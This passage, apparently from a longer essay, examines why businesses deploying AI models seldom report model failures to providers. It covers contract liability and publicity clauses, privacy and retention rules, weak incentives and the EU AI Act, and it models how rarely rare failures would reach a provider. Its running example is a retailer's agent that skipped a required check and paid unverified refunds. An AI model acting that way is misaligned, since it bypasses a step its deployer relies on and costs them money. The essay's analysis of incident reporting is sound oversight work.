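Under the OpenAI agreement, the customer is solely responsible for judging whether the model's output is accurate and suitable for its purpose. The standard version also makes the customer cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over the customer's application. A retailer that reports a fault is therefore describing a failure it has agreed to answer for, and a lawyer for one of its shoppers might later obtain the report. Legislators can reduce this worry slightly. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says the European Commission has made clear that a report about a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this applies to reports made under a legal duty that the retailer doesn't have.

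The OpenAI agreement also bars either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A postmortem that said "our agent runs on an OpenAI model and it skipped this check" might count as such a statement. The retailer could ask for permission or leave out the name, but then other businesses couldn't tell from an unnamed report whether they use the same model. The clause doesn't stop the retailer from sending OpenAI a private report.

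Privacy and confidentiality are stronger obstacles in some industries than in others. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that when Anthropic first required 30-day retention for its newest models, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them, and Microsoft restricted their use internally. The headline overstates the later change, since Anthropic still keeps the text by default. Firms that won't let a provider hold ordinary conversations for a month are unlikely to send it the conversations that went worst. But privacy is a weak reason to report nothing, because the retailer can reproduce the refund fault with an invented customer.

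The main obstacle to reporting for an ordinary deployer is probably that it gains nothing. The retailer stopped the overpayments by changing its own refund tool, which took less work than writing a good report. If the provider later improves the model, competitors will benefit as much as the retailer. The local fix also makes the fault easier to forget, because the tool now rejects any attempt by the model to pay without checking, and no money is lost. Unless the retailer counts the rejected attempts, it will soon have no evidence of the fault to report.

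Some laws set reporting deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a firm that doesn't look for failures has fewer to report. The AI Act partly counters this by also requiring providers and deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, but deployers of other systems can avoid learning of failures by not scoring their traffic.

The retailer still has practical reasons to report the fault. Its rule covers one tool, but the model's tendency to skip steps might affect other, unprotected tools. The provider can test for the fault before the next release, so the retailer could avoid discovering it again. Large customers also have some influence. Anthropic began offering limited zero retention after businesses objected to its policy, so a provider can respond when enough customers raise the same problem.

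Sharing matters most for rare failures. Suppose a failure happens 10 times a month at one business, and the business's sampled judge has a 26% chance of flagging at least one case. If 20 businesses of the same size had the same fault and the same kind of judge, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a real case in a month would be 99.8%. If every business recognised the real cases among its flags but only one in ten then told the provider, the chance that the provider would hear about the fault that month would fall to about 41%. The provider would need nearly six months to have a 95% chance of receiving even one report, and it might dismiss a single report as a problem with one customer's instructions.

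The one-in-ten figure is invented, because there appears to be no published data on how many of the failures deployers find reach the model provider. The published results of the practitioner surveys described earlier don't cover whom teams tell. The providers' retention and feedback policies don't give the number of reports received from deployers or the share that led to a change in a model. Datadog's report doesn't count behavioural failures, and the incident databases include only failures that have been made public. A provider could fill much of this gap by publishing how many reports of misbehaviour it receives from businesses each quarter, how many it reproduces, and how many concern faults its own tests missed.
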